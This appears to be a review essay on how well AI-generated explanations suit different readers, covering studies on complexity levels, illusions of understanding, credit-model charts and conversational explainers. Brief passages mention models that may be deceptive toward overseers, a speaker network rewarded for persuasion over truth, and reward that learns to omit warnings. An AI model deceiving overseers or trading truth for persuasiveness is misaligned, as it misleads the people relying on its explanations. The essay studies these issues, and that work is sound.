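In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) let readers choose how complex the answers are. Sixteen people, mostly students and researchers in technical fields, used two chatbots to explore topics they knew little about. One was an ordinary chatbot, and the other had a slider that switched each answer between five levels. Thirteen valued the extra control. When participants moved the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter text. But ten said the levels should differ more, and six saw little difference between levels 1 and 2 or between levels 4 and 5.

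Panigrahi and August then tested several newer models on 98 scientific questions. For each question, a model received an expert's answer and rewrote it for five readers: a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. They measured each version's jargon (the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar English words), information (the number of separate facts that GPT-4.1 found in the text) and length (in characters). A set of five versions passed on a measure only if that measure rose at every step from college student to senior researcher.

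The table shows the share of questions each model passed. For the last column, Panigrahi and August changed the five readers to a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert.

| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three | Jargon, child to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% | 60% |
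| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra reasoning | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% | 47% |

The criterion is very strict, so the best result for jargon with the original readers, 46%, is better than it looks. Five different scores can come in 120 orders, and only one of those orders rises at every step, so versions in random order would pass 0.8% of the time. A model that got each step right 82% of the time would pass only about 45% of the time if the steps were independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra reasoning raised jargon in 99% of cases between the college student and the junior PhD student, and in 77% between the postdoctoral researcher and the senior researcher. Panigrahi and August describe a 51% pass rate for information as close to chance, which would be true of a single step but not of all four.

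GPT-5.1 did worse, using more jargon for the senior researcher than for the postdoctoral researcher in only 28% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This may not be a mistake, because two researchers in the same field know much the same vocabulary. All the models did better on jargon when the readers ranged from a child to an expert.

Length rose much more reliably than jargon or information, but a longer text isn't always harder. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5's version for a postdoctoral researcher was longer than its version for a senior PhD student, partly because only the postdoc's version explained the term "meta-reason" in plain words. In another, GPT-5.1 wrote about "achieving robust, high-titer expression in suitable production platforms" for the junior PhD student and about "platform selection" for the senior one.

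Panigrahi and August don't know how large a difference has to be before a reader notices it. The comments about the slider suggest that the differences produced by GPT-5 mini, the model behind it, were often too small to notice. They ran their tests between November 2025 and January 2026, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### Guessing whom an explanation is for

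*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raters could tell which audience an explanation was written for. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained work plans that an automated planner had made for teams of robots and people. It wrote 36 explanations about building-site plans and 36 about farm plans, with equal numbers for AI experts, finance or administrative staff, and non-experts. Five computer scientists guessed the intended audience of each explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm, compared with 33.3% by chance.

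| Intended audience | Correct guesses, building site | Correct guesses, farm |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 44.0% | 90.0% |
| Finance or administrative staff | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Non-experts | 36.7% | 23.3% |

The overall figures are somewhat higher than the averages of these columns, perhaps because they leave out "unsure" answers. The explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognise, and on the farm the guesses about them were worse than chance. But Vázquez and colleagues generated every combination of audience, tone, format and level of detail, so half of the prompts for non-experts asked for a technical, formal tone. Readers were unlikely to recognise all of those texts as written for laypeople. Also, none of the five readers worked in finance.

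A language model's style is easy to change. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) examines explanations of a model's predictions for patients, clinicians and data scientists, and finds that naming the reader's role in the prompt is enough to change the style measurably. The system it proposes also changes the content, leaving out the raw numbers for patients.

*$S^3$-Bench* (2026) tests how well spoken science assistants adapt to the learner. A language model reads each conversation and guesses whether the learner is a beginner, an undergraduate, a graduate or an expert. The assistant gets a higher score for adapting when the guesses are right more often. But the conversation includes the learner's own questions, which may reveal their level, so a guess could be right even if the assistant answers everybody in the same way.

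### Summaries of research for the public

Medical publishers and others print plain-language summaries so that people outside a field can follow its research. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) tested whether one such summary suits the whole public. In three studies with 199, 191 and 203 people, each participant read about three research papers, each at a different level of complexity. The most complex version always consisted of sentences from the paper. A science writer wrote the two simpler versions in the first study, GPT-3 wrote them in the second, and GPT-3.5 in the third.

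In the first study, people who had never heard of a topic rated the simplest summary 1.49 points easier to read than the most complex one, on a five-point scale, and were 1.16 points more confident that they had understood it. The results with GPT-3 were similar. People who knew more about the topic rated all the summaries about equally. August and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the summaries.

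The simplest versions in these two studies were easier partly because they said less. The science writer's contained 48% of the facts in the most complex version, and GPT-3's contained 42%. For the third study, August and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to explain details instead of removing them. Its simplest summaries kept 98% of the facts but averaged 1,005 words, compared with 483 for the most complex version. As in the classroom models, covering everything made more work for readers, and the simplest version's advantage for newcomers shrank to 0.36 points for ease and 0.42 for confidence.

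August and colleagues also warn that knowledgeable readers skip more of a simple summary, especially the section on the study's limitations. The evidence is thin. In the first study, it comes from 26 readings by people who knew the topic fairly well. In the second, readers claimed to have published research on the topic in 54 of 573 cases, compared with 5 of 609 in the third study and none in the first. The second study had looser recruitment rules and more cheating, so some of these readers probably weren't experts. In the third study, people with moderate knowledge skipped more of the middle version, not the simplest one.

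*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested comprehension in 50 people without medical training. Each person read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on their conversation. They averaged 9.83 points on the tests after the personalised summaries and 9.03 after the experts' summaries. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse.

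This result with a recent model is promising, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 chose the right level for each reader. The conversation itself may have taught people something, the summaries also differed in length and style, and everyone read the experts' summaries first. People's ratings of the summaries barely correlated with their test scores (0.08 at most). Chan and colleagues report that *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) found that people understood human-written summaries better than model-written ones, although they rated the two similarly.

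In a separate experiment without readers, Chan and colleagues gave five models a profile of each participant. The researchers estimated each participant's preferred reading level from health websites the person had recently used, which is a rough guide to what someone can understand. GPT-5.2 missed this level by an average of 4.0 school grades without a profile and 3.6 with a list of the person's characteristics. With the list, its summaries provided 55% of the requested help, such as definitions or background, up from 33%. So the profile affected what GPT-5.2 covered more than how difficult its writing was. The summaries also became less reliable, as the share of added explanations supported by medical papers fell from 64% to 51%.

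Language models don't necessarily simplify when they summarise. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that very short summaries by language models scored as harder to read than both human-written ones and the original abstracts, on all seven readability formulas it used. The paper suggests that human authors think more about readers from other fields, but it doesn't test this.

### Why the texts drift towards the middle

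Joshi and colleagues tested whether the drift came from GPT-4 having seen simple answers to certain questions during training. When raters mistook its high-school or graduate answers for elementary ones, the questions tended to resemble those on the Reddit forum for simple explanations. This fits the idea, but everyday questions may just have simpler answers. Having seen simple answers in training also can't explain why so many elementary answers came out too hard.

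They also suggest that GPT-4 writes for a typical layperson by default and adjusts too little when a prompt names a different reader. They report that its answers without a specified reader resemble its high-school answers on every measure, but their figures are more mixed. The default answers average 5.1 sentences, which is closer to the elementary answers (4.6) than to the high-school ones (7.1), while on one vocabulary-based formula they are closer to the graduate answers. Training on pooled ratings could produce such a default, because it rewards whatever most raters prefer, but none of these studies tested that.

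The evidence that the choice of audiences matters is better, because Panigrahi and August changed the five readers and kept the questions the same. The source text may also explain some of the difficulty with their original readers. The models could use only the information in the expert's answer, so they had little to add for a senior researcher once they had included that information in an earlier version.

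Vázquez and colleagues suspect that technical content makes an explanation seem written for experts, whatever its tone. Even when the reader was a non-expert, they prompted the model to explain the "Pareto front", the set of plans that offer the best trade-offs between cost and the chance of success. They didn't test prompts without this requirement.

Part of the drift could also come from the raters. Someone who is unsure which of three levels a text suits may pick the middle one. Raters did recognise the level of most of the web texts, so they were willing to use the other two levels when the differences were clear. Showing raters two of GPT-4's answers to the same question side by side would test this explanation, but Joshi and colleagues showed only one at a time.

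A model may be able to write at more levels of complexity than its response to a single prompt shows. For their second study, August and colleagues used 14 prompts to have GPT-3 write summaries for readers ranging from a first-grade student to a college-educated adult. A separate program then picked the simplest and the most complex summaries. In the simplest, 28% of the words were outside the 1,000 most common in English, compared with 51% in the most complex. The science writer's two versions differed much less, at 43% and 47%.

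## Do people notice when an explanation has not answered their question?

Panigrahi and August's slider helps readers who can tell that an answer doesn't suit them, but readers who wrongly believe they have understood have no reason to use it. Psychologists were studying this mistake more than twenty years ago, and researchers have since looked for it in people who read explanations of credit models.

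### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood things like zips and can openers. As Gaviria and Corredor describe in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024), participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step account of how the thing works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and then rated their understanding again.

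People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain something, by about half a standard deviation in two of the experiments. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists several suggested causes of people's illusion that they understand things better than they do. People who can name the parts of a device may assume they know how the parts work together. They overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen, and they rarely practise explaining. It is also hard to say what a complete explanation would contain, while a question such as the capital of France has one clear answer. Expertise doesn't remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study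 in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not how well they could explain everyday topics.

Knowing that somebody else understands something can also make people feel that they understand it better themselves. In an experiment described by Brown University (2016), 257 volunteers read brief descriptions of phenomena, with a reminder that a description is not an explanation. They rated their own understanding at 2.10 on average if they read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and at 1.90 otherwise. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, predicts that such illusions will grow as AI makes answers easier to get, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up.

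Some researchers dispute Rozenblit and Keil's interpretation. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, argue that people misread the first rating question. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. People may therefore start by rating how well they can use a zip. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people also become less confident that they understand a topic after explaining an unrelated one, so they don't have to discover a gap in their knowledge of that topic first. On any of these interpretations, the first rating is a poor guide to whether someone could explain the mechanism.

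### Lenders who thought they understood the model

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people using AI explanations. Their participants played private lenders on a website where people request loans. A model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, such as credit history and number of dependants. The explanations came from SHAP, an attribution method that takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from an average of 32%.

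Participants saw 16 loan requests in a table, with red shading on facts that raised the risk and blue on facts that lowered it. They could load more requests or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction. They then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked in general, answered eight questions about its predictions for other borrowers, and saw their results. Forty people did this with a moderator and 107 did it alone online. The table shows how they rated their own understanding at each stage, from 1 to 7.

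| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average, and the online group 2.66. Guessing would give about 1.9. Before seeing any explanation, the online participants rated their understanding above level 4, which meant understanding the relative importance of the features. By the end, they rated it lower.

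Writing an account lowered the ratings only in the moderated group, whose members spent an average of 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 for the online participants. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself corrects overconfidence only if people are willing to make the effort. The online participants hardly changed their ratings until they saw their results. That differs from what Rozenblit and Keil observed, since anyone might lower their rating after getting most of a test wrong. Nobody took the test without seeing explanations first, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved people's predictions.

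It does suggest why confident people did badly. Each row of the table explained one prediction, but the test required people to know how the model behaves in general. The same fact can raise one borrower's risk a lot and barely affect another's. One participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, overlooking other features that mattered, such as gender.

### Four questions and three charts

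Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, examined such inferences one at a time. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The interviewees read about Alex, whose application for a higher credit limit had scored 31 out of 100 when approval required 50. They saw three explanations of the score, one after another:

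- a feature-importance chart, made with SHAP, which showed how far each of six features had raised or lowered the score
- a counterfactual, which showed the smallest changes that would lead to approval
- a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which showed how the score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same

Each chart has its own explanatory scope, the set of questions it can correctly answer. Xuan and colleagues asked the same four questions about each chart and told the interviewees to use only that chart. The table shows which questions each chart answered and, for the others, how many of the nine interviewees inferred an answer anyway.

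| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features affected the score most? | In the chart | 7 | 9 |
| Did this feature's current value raise or lower the score? | In the chart | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | In the chart |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | In the chart | In the chart |

People generally read a chart correctly when it contained the answer. When it didn't, they seldom said so and instead made assumptions about how the chart worked. For example, one interviewee decided that the on-time payment rate had affected Alex's score the most because it had the steepest ICE curve.

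However, the curve shows what would happen if Alex's payment rate were different, not how much his present rate contributed to the 31 points. A feature can have a steep curve even if it contributed nothing. Suppose someone with 25,000 euros of debt, a neutral postcode and no missed payments asks the invented bank for 20,000 euros. The debt takes 250 points off the starting 600, leaving 350, and the bank refuses the loan because it requires 400. A missed payment would take off another 100 points, while another 1,000 euros of debt would take off 10, so the curve for missed payments could easily look steeper. Anyone who ranked the features by steepness would then blame the refusal on missed payments, although the applicant has none.

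All nine interviewees also assumed that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants. One of them, using the feature-importance chart, reasoned that three features had lowered the score, so their values must be low and Alex should raise them. But a feature can also lower a score because its value is too high, as debt does at the invented bank.

### Leaky explanations

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term they adapt from software engineering. Every explanation leaves out details of how a program produced it. An explanation is leaky when a reader needs those details to work out what follows from it. The ICE curves work well for someone who wants to know what a better payment record would do, but they are leaky for someone who wants to know what mattered most.

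On this account, the error comes from the combination of a chart, a question and an assumption, so it makes little sense to blame only the reader. But almost any explanation will be leaky for some question, so the term is most useful when researchers also find out which questions people try to answer with a chart, as Xuan and colleagues did.

Next, the interviewees saw all three charts on one screen. Together the charts answered all four questions, but seeing them didn't reliably correct the earlier mistakes. People tended to keep using the chart they found most intuitive. One interviewee, who had ranked the features from the ICE curves, found that the feature-importance chart seemed to match the ranking and took this as proof that the method was sound. Another couldn't make sense of the feature-importance chart and ignored it.

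A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable chart didn't reliably help either. One interviewee read about feature importance but still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. The chatbot had given the right information without explaining why the counterfactual couldn't provide it. A correct second explanation can therefore leave a misunderstanding of the first uncorrected, though nine interviews are too few to show how common this is.

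### Telling people what a chart can't show

Research on teaching suggests a remedy. Readers give up a misconception more readily if a text explains why it is wrong and also offers the correct idea. Xuan and colleagues applied this principle in the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and a written description of each chart's purpose, method and limits. When someone asks a question that the current chart can't answer, the chatbot explains why and shows a chart that can. Ordinary programs calculate the charts, so the language model can't make up the numbers. The model still has to choose the right program, which it did for 83 of the 100 questions the researchers checked.

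They tested it online with 316 people, most of whom had little knowledge of AI. Half saw feature-importance charts and half saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group got only the chart and a brief note on what it showed. A second group could also question a restricted chatbot that explained which questions the chart couldn't answer but offered no alternative. A third group used the full Navigator. Each of the six groups had 51 to 54 members.

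After studying two sample applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people chose that answer for those six.

| What people had while studying | Feature importance | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
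| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With feature-importance charts and no chatbot, people did about as well as if they had guessed at random from the listed answers, which would be right roughly 28% of the time. Explaining the chart's limits helped significantly for both kinds of chart, and adding a second chart helped significantly more. People who had used the Navigator also did better on the questions the chart could answer, by 12.8 percentage points for feature importance and 13.4 for ICE curves, so they hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time.

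The comparison with the chart-only groups probably overstates the benefit of the chatbots. Before using a chatbot, people read that their goal was to identify what the chart "can or cannot provide", and they saw sample questions about the chart's limits. They also spent about 16 minutes on the whole study, while the chart-only groups spent ten. These differences can't explain the Navigator's lead over the restricted chatbot, because both of those groups got the same instructions and took about the same time.

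Xuan and colleagues did not include a group that got a suitable second chart without any discussion of limits, so the evidence that a suitable second chart alone isn't enough comes only from the interviews. Even after using the Navigator, people gave an unsupported answer to more than a third of the questions that the chart couldn't answer.

### Texts that make people feel they understand

A study that measured only perceived understanding and trust would not detect any of this. Truss and colleagues ran such a study, in which they added texts by GPT-5.6 Sol to charts. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works", but four of the seven charts explained only a single prediction. The texts raised agreement about as much for those four (0.36 points) as for the charts about a whole model (0.32). Someone who agrees with that statement after reading about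 one prediction may be making the same leap as Chromik and colleagues' lenders.

Almost all of the rise in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points) was statistically associated with the rise in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues accept that the texts may have either helped people understand the charts or sounded logical enough to create an illusion of understanding.

The instructions to the language model listed six things to cover, including how to read the chart and its practical implications, but not what the chart leaves out. The model sometimes added this anyway. In its text about the faulty circuit board, it noted that the heatmap showed the location of the detected anomaly, not its cause or the kind of defect. Only a test could show whether readers understood this.

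Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. UC Irvine (2025) reports that adding phrases that express uncertainty can help people judge which answers to believe. A bank could therefore get higher ratings for its refusal letters by making them longer, whether or not they answered the applicants' questions.

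### What a satisfaction score rewards

People can penalise an explanation for leaving something out only if they notice the omission. Suppose 100 applicants compare two versions of a letter, one of which adds a warning that the chart doesn't show how to improve the score. Seventy believe the chart does show this, so they see the warning as clutter and choose the shorter letter. The other thirty choose the letter with the warning. Because the standard RLHF reward follows the majority, a model trained on these choices learns to leave the warning out.

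The online study found a hint of this. People who had used the restricted chatbot rated the feature-importance chart as significantly less detailed than people who had seen only the chart did, even though both groups saw the same kind of chart and the chatbot users understood its limits better. Optimising for that rating would favour explanations that leave out the limits. The ratings for ICE curves didn't differ significantly.

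However, people aren't always more satisfied when an explanation leaves out its limits. The people Liao and colleagues surveyed wanted explanations to describe their own limits, although they were rating an idea and not a particular chart. Users of the full Navigator also rated the feature-importance chart as more detailed than users of the restricted chatbot did. They seem to have been less bothered by the chart's limits when they could find the answer elsewhere.

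### Is false confidence always harmful?

An applicant may misjudge what a chart shows and still make a good decision. The invented applicant with 310 points has a bar of −60 for debt and might infer that paying off the debt would raise the score. A feature-importance chart doesn't establish that, but it is true at this bank. Under Xuan and colleagues' test, the inference would count as a mistake even though it does no harm. Some of their participants may also have been using sensible background knowledge, such as that paying on time usually improves a credit score. Their results therefore measure how often people infer more than a chart supports, not how often this leads to a bad decision.

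Applicants usually can't tell which unsupported inferences are safe. With a different model, paying off one kind of debt might make no difference, or help only people with a long credit history. A regulator who generalised from one applicant's chart to all applicants could miss unlawful treatment of a whole group.

The bank is in a better position because it can run the model to check whether a tempting inference holds. It could then warn people only about inferences that would mislead them. Xuan and colleagues also advise against listing every limit at the start, since readers would have to work out which ones mattered to them. In the invented bank's case, the inference about debt needs no warning. But the same applicant's chart has a much shorter bar for postcode (−30), so the applicant might infer that postcode can safely be ignored. The bank should warn against that inference, because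 postcode would decide the outcome once the applicant had paid off the debt.

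## Does tailoring or conversation close the gap?

A bank that wants to warn people against wrong inferences has to know what each person is likely to infer. Its software can guess this from the data it holds about them, they can choose between versions of the explanation, or a chatbot can find out by talking to them.

### Training a speaker against a listener

To build the guess into the objective, developers need some model of the recipient. Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, explain the labels that an image classifier gives to pictures, such as the species of a bird. One neural network, the speaker, receives the classifier's internal representation of a picture and picks a few claims from a fixed list, such as "yellow belly: yes". A second network, the listener, gets only the claims and has to guess the classifier's label. The researchers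 rank the speaker's explanations by

score = fidelity(u, x) + α · log P(ŷ | u)

Here, u is the set of claims, x is the picture, ŷ is the classifier's label, and P is the probability the listener gives to that label. Fidelity depends on the share of claims that are true of the picture, and α sets how much P matters. If α is zero, the speaker only describes the picture.

In each round of training, the speaker produces four explanations per picture. Ranking them gives six pairs, each with a preferred explanation, and the speaker learns from these pairs much as a language model learns from raters' choices. The listener then trains on the speaker's new explanations. Training the speaker requires only these preferences, so developers could also collect them from people.

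With 200 bird species and six claims per picture, the listener recovered the classifier's label 53% of the time when the speaker was trained for the listener as well as for fidelity, compared with 13% when it was trained for fidelity alone. Fidelity here measures whether claims are true of the picture, not whether they are faithful to how the classifier decided. "Black wing" can be true of the bird and useful to the listener even if the classifier ignored the wing. On chest X-rays, the speaker trained for the listener got more of its claims wrong than the purely descriptive one, possibly because it was rewarded for persuasion as well as truth.

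Teneggi and colleagues motivate the method with doctors and patients, but they tested it on listener networks instead of people. The "doctor" network became less confident when an explanation contained few medical terms, and the "patient" network became less confident when it contained few everyday terms. The speaker learned to switch vocabulary without making either listener less accurate. This shows that the method can follow a listener's preference, but the test doesn't show whether a patient would understand the explanation.

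The researchers tested the bird explanations on 40 people, who studied five species and then identified birds from the claims alone. Guessing would get 20% right. For the American goldfinch, people got only 6% right with the purely descriptive explanations, which never mentioned that the bird is yellow. The table compares people with the listener networks for two speakers that had trained with a listener. One could use any claim, while the other learned to avoid claims about the bill, tail and shape, which the researchers thought most people would find hard to judge.

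| Species | Any claim: people | Any claim: network | Restricted claims: people | Restricted claims: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 52% | 100% | 79% | 96% |
| Wilson's warbler | 60% | 83% | 36% | 96% |
| Black and white warbler | 71% | 100% | 94% | 87% |

People did better overall with the listener-trained explanations than with the descriptive ones. The guess about what people would find hard was right for two of these species but wrong for Wilson's warbler, where the bill was useful to them. The network's results didn't show this, because it did better on that bird without the bill. Each human figure is based on only about 32 answers, and the researchers had picked species that the networks recognised well. Even so, a gap of 60 percentage points between network and people is a good reason not to use the network in place of people.

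Each speaker was also trained for one kind of listener at a time, so the method doesn't yet address a mixed audience. Teneggi and colleagues leave for future work a speaker that can adapt to several listeners.

### Guessing expertise from the way someone types

A chatbot has more information about its user than a picture classifier does, because the user has to type a question. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) uses both the wording of the question and the rhythm of the typing to estimate how much the user knows about the topic. The questions are about the world rather than a model's behaviour. GPT-4.1 receives the question, a summary of the pauses, corrections and typing speed for each word, and ten other questions from the same person, each with a self-reported level of expertise. It places the new question on a five-step scale from novice to expert, and a language model then writes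 an answer for that level.

Forty students asked 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business. The full system's estimate of a student's level was on average 0.40 steps away from the level the student had claimed, compared with 0.49 using the wording alone and 0.79 using the typing alone. One student asked to be told everything about two methods of scheduling computer tasks, which looks like a novice's request. But the student typed the technical terms fluently, and the full system correctly classified the question as an expert's.

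Park and colleagues report that ExPerT cuts the error of the best earlier method, 1.16 steps, by two-thirds. But that method is very easy to beat. Students rated themselves novices on 651 of the questions, so a program that always answered "novice" would have had an error of only 0.95 steps. ExPerT was also given ten of each student's own ratings and instructed to treat them as the main evidence.

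Students rated their satisfaction with answers tailored to the level they had claimed at 4.36 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.71 for ordinary answers. Sixteen students later compared both kinds with answers tailored to the system's estimate of their level. Answers for the estimated level scored 3.98, about the same as the 4.01 for the claimed level, while ordinary answers scored 3.59.

None of this shows that tailoring helped anyone learn. The students took a nine-question quiz, but each had seen both a tailored and an untailored answer to every question, so their scores don't show whether tailoring made a difference.

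Asking people about their expertise is simpler than inferring it from how they type, and it avoids recording their typing. Typing patterns can help identify a person, and they also vary with tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment. The students who rated themselves higher also tended to do better on the quiz. Those who considered themselves proficient or expert averaged more than 7, and self-described novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8. A complexity slider gives readers a similar choice without making them label themselves.

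Both work badly for overconfident readers. Someone who wrongly claims to be an expert gets an answer without the definition they needed, and a system that learns to reproduce people's claims will make the same mistake about them. Wrong guesses can also cancel the whole benefit of tailoring, as in the invented example of a bank that misjudged 30% of its experts and novices. If software does guess, it is better to guess what someone knows about the topic than their personality, which has shown only weak links with understanding.

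### A model that keeps track of what the user knows

A guess matters less if the next exchange can correct it. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, build a proposal on this. Traditional interpretability research opens a model up and inspects it, whereas these researchers at Google DeepMind want the model itself to help people understand it. They call a method "agentic" if it has three properties:

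- The model takes the initiative, for example by offering a clarification nobody asked for.
- The explanation develops over several turns.
- The model keeps a picture of what the user knows and gets wrong, and uses it to help the user build a picture of the model.

The model's picture of the user can be as simple as a record that they have never heard of gravitational waves, or as elaborate as an organised map of what they have understood. Kim and colleagues argue that without such a picture, the model has to guess what the user needs or write out everything they might need, and the user has to keep repeating how much they already know. In one of their hypothetical examples, a chess program talks to a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability.

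They value the user's understanding of the model for its own sake, not only as a means to better decisions, because they worry that people will otherwise fall behind as models improve. Their position paper reports no experiment.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge two limits of conversation. It is an inefficient way to reach a complete account of a model, since it covers only what comes up. It also depends on the model's cooperation, so they think inspection may be better for models that may be deceptive, and for safety-critical uses generally. They suggest combining the two by questioning a model while altering its internal workings. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with changes that the researchers can see. This might work in a laboratory, but loan applicants don't have access to a model's internal workings.

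Current chatbots also probably lack an adequate picture of the user. Liu, Li and Briskin (2026), in *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations*, point out that a chatbot's memory may fail to distinguish what someone knows from what they misunderstand. If an applicant mentions three times that income decided the score, the chatbot might record that they already know about income, even if they are mistaken. Liu and colleagues sketch a system that would revise its model of the audience based on people's questions and actions. It could also test people directly, though this might interrupt the explanation.

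Their proposal, which they haven't evaluated, is a system that starts from a fixed communication goal and steers the user back when questions drift from it. This makes sense for a journalist explaining a study of coffee and diabetes. But if a bank set the goal as explaining an applicant's missed payments, a question about postcodes could count as drift, and the system could serve the bank even while adapting to the applicant.

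### What people learned from talking to an explainer

TalkToModel (2023), an early system for explaining models through conversation, let people ask about models that predict diabetes, rearrest or loan default. According to *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it relied on templates and could handle only a limited set of questions. Researchers who study explanation as co-construction, in which the recipient's questions help shape the explanation, also need to measure what the recipient gains. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) does this by having people predict a model's outputs before and after a dialogue about the model.

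Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot to answer free-form questions about feature attributions for pictures. They used conversations the chatbot had generated itself, after filtering out answers that looked false. Sixty people without a background in explainable AI first tried to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers from their explanations alone. Someone guessing would be right a third of the time. Then one group talked to the trained chatbot, another talked to the ordinary model it was built from, and a third reread the explanation for 15 minutes. Afterwards they all tried again. The table averages the results over four attribution methods and shows perceived understanding on a seven-point scale.

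| Group | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Perceived understanding before | Perceived understanding after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the explanation | 45% | 47% | 4.15 | 4.10 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 46% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.70 |
| Trained chatbot | 46% | 67% | 3.90 | 5.20 |

This is a real gain on a test, although each group had only 20 people, five for each attribution method. Conversation alone was not enough. The ordinary chatbot raised perceived understanding more than half as much as the trained one did, but raised correct choices well under half as much. It was also less accurate. Depending on the type of question, raters judged 70% to 77% of its sampled answers factually correct, compared with 80% to 87% of the trained chatbot's.

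The researchers chose pictures for which the more accurate classifier also had the more sensible-looking explanation, so someone who learned to trust sensible-looking explanations would do well on this test but could make serious mistakes elsewhere. The people who reread the explanation also got no new information, while the others could ask anything. Of the 358 questions those others asked, 87 were about basics such as what a deep learning model is, so a page of definitions might have helped too.

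*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a fixed list of questions and answers. Forty-two people predicted bicycle rentals with the help of a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data, so it made visible mistakes. Everyone saw graphs of how each feature affected the prediction. Half could question the chatbot, and the others had the list, which the researchers had written partly from what people asked in a pretest. Both groups then answered questions about the model without this help.

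The chatbot group answered 50% of the questions about how the model worked correctly, and the other group 47%. Guessing would give 20%. On spotting where the model went wrong, they scored 34% and 31%. Neither difference was significant, and the chatbot group's own predictions were slightly less accurate. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change much, but the first comparison is less conclusive than that. Its margin of error runs from about 9 points worse with the chatbot to 15 points better. People also made only modest use of the help, and there was no group without it, so the study can't show whether either kind was useful.

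The largest and least encouraging of these trials, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some got only the advice, while others could also explore five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, one of two chats with buttons, or a GPT-4 chatbot they could type to.

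The paper's tests don't support its abstract's claim that conversation improved understanding. The dashboard and button-based chat groups didn't differ significantly, and the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than all three on the objective measure. That measure is questionable, though, because it compared the three features people named as most important to their own decision with the features that mattered most to the AI. A loan officer who understood that the AI relied on postcodes but refused to use them would score badly.

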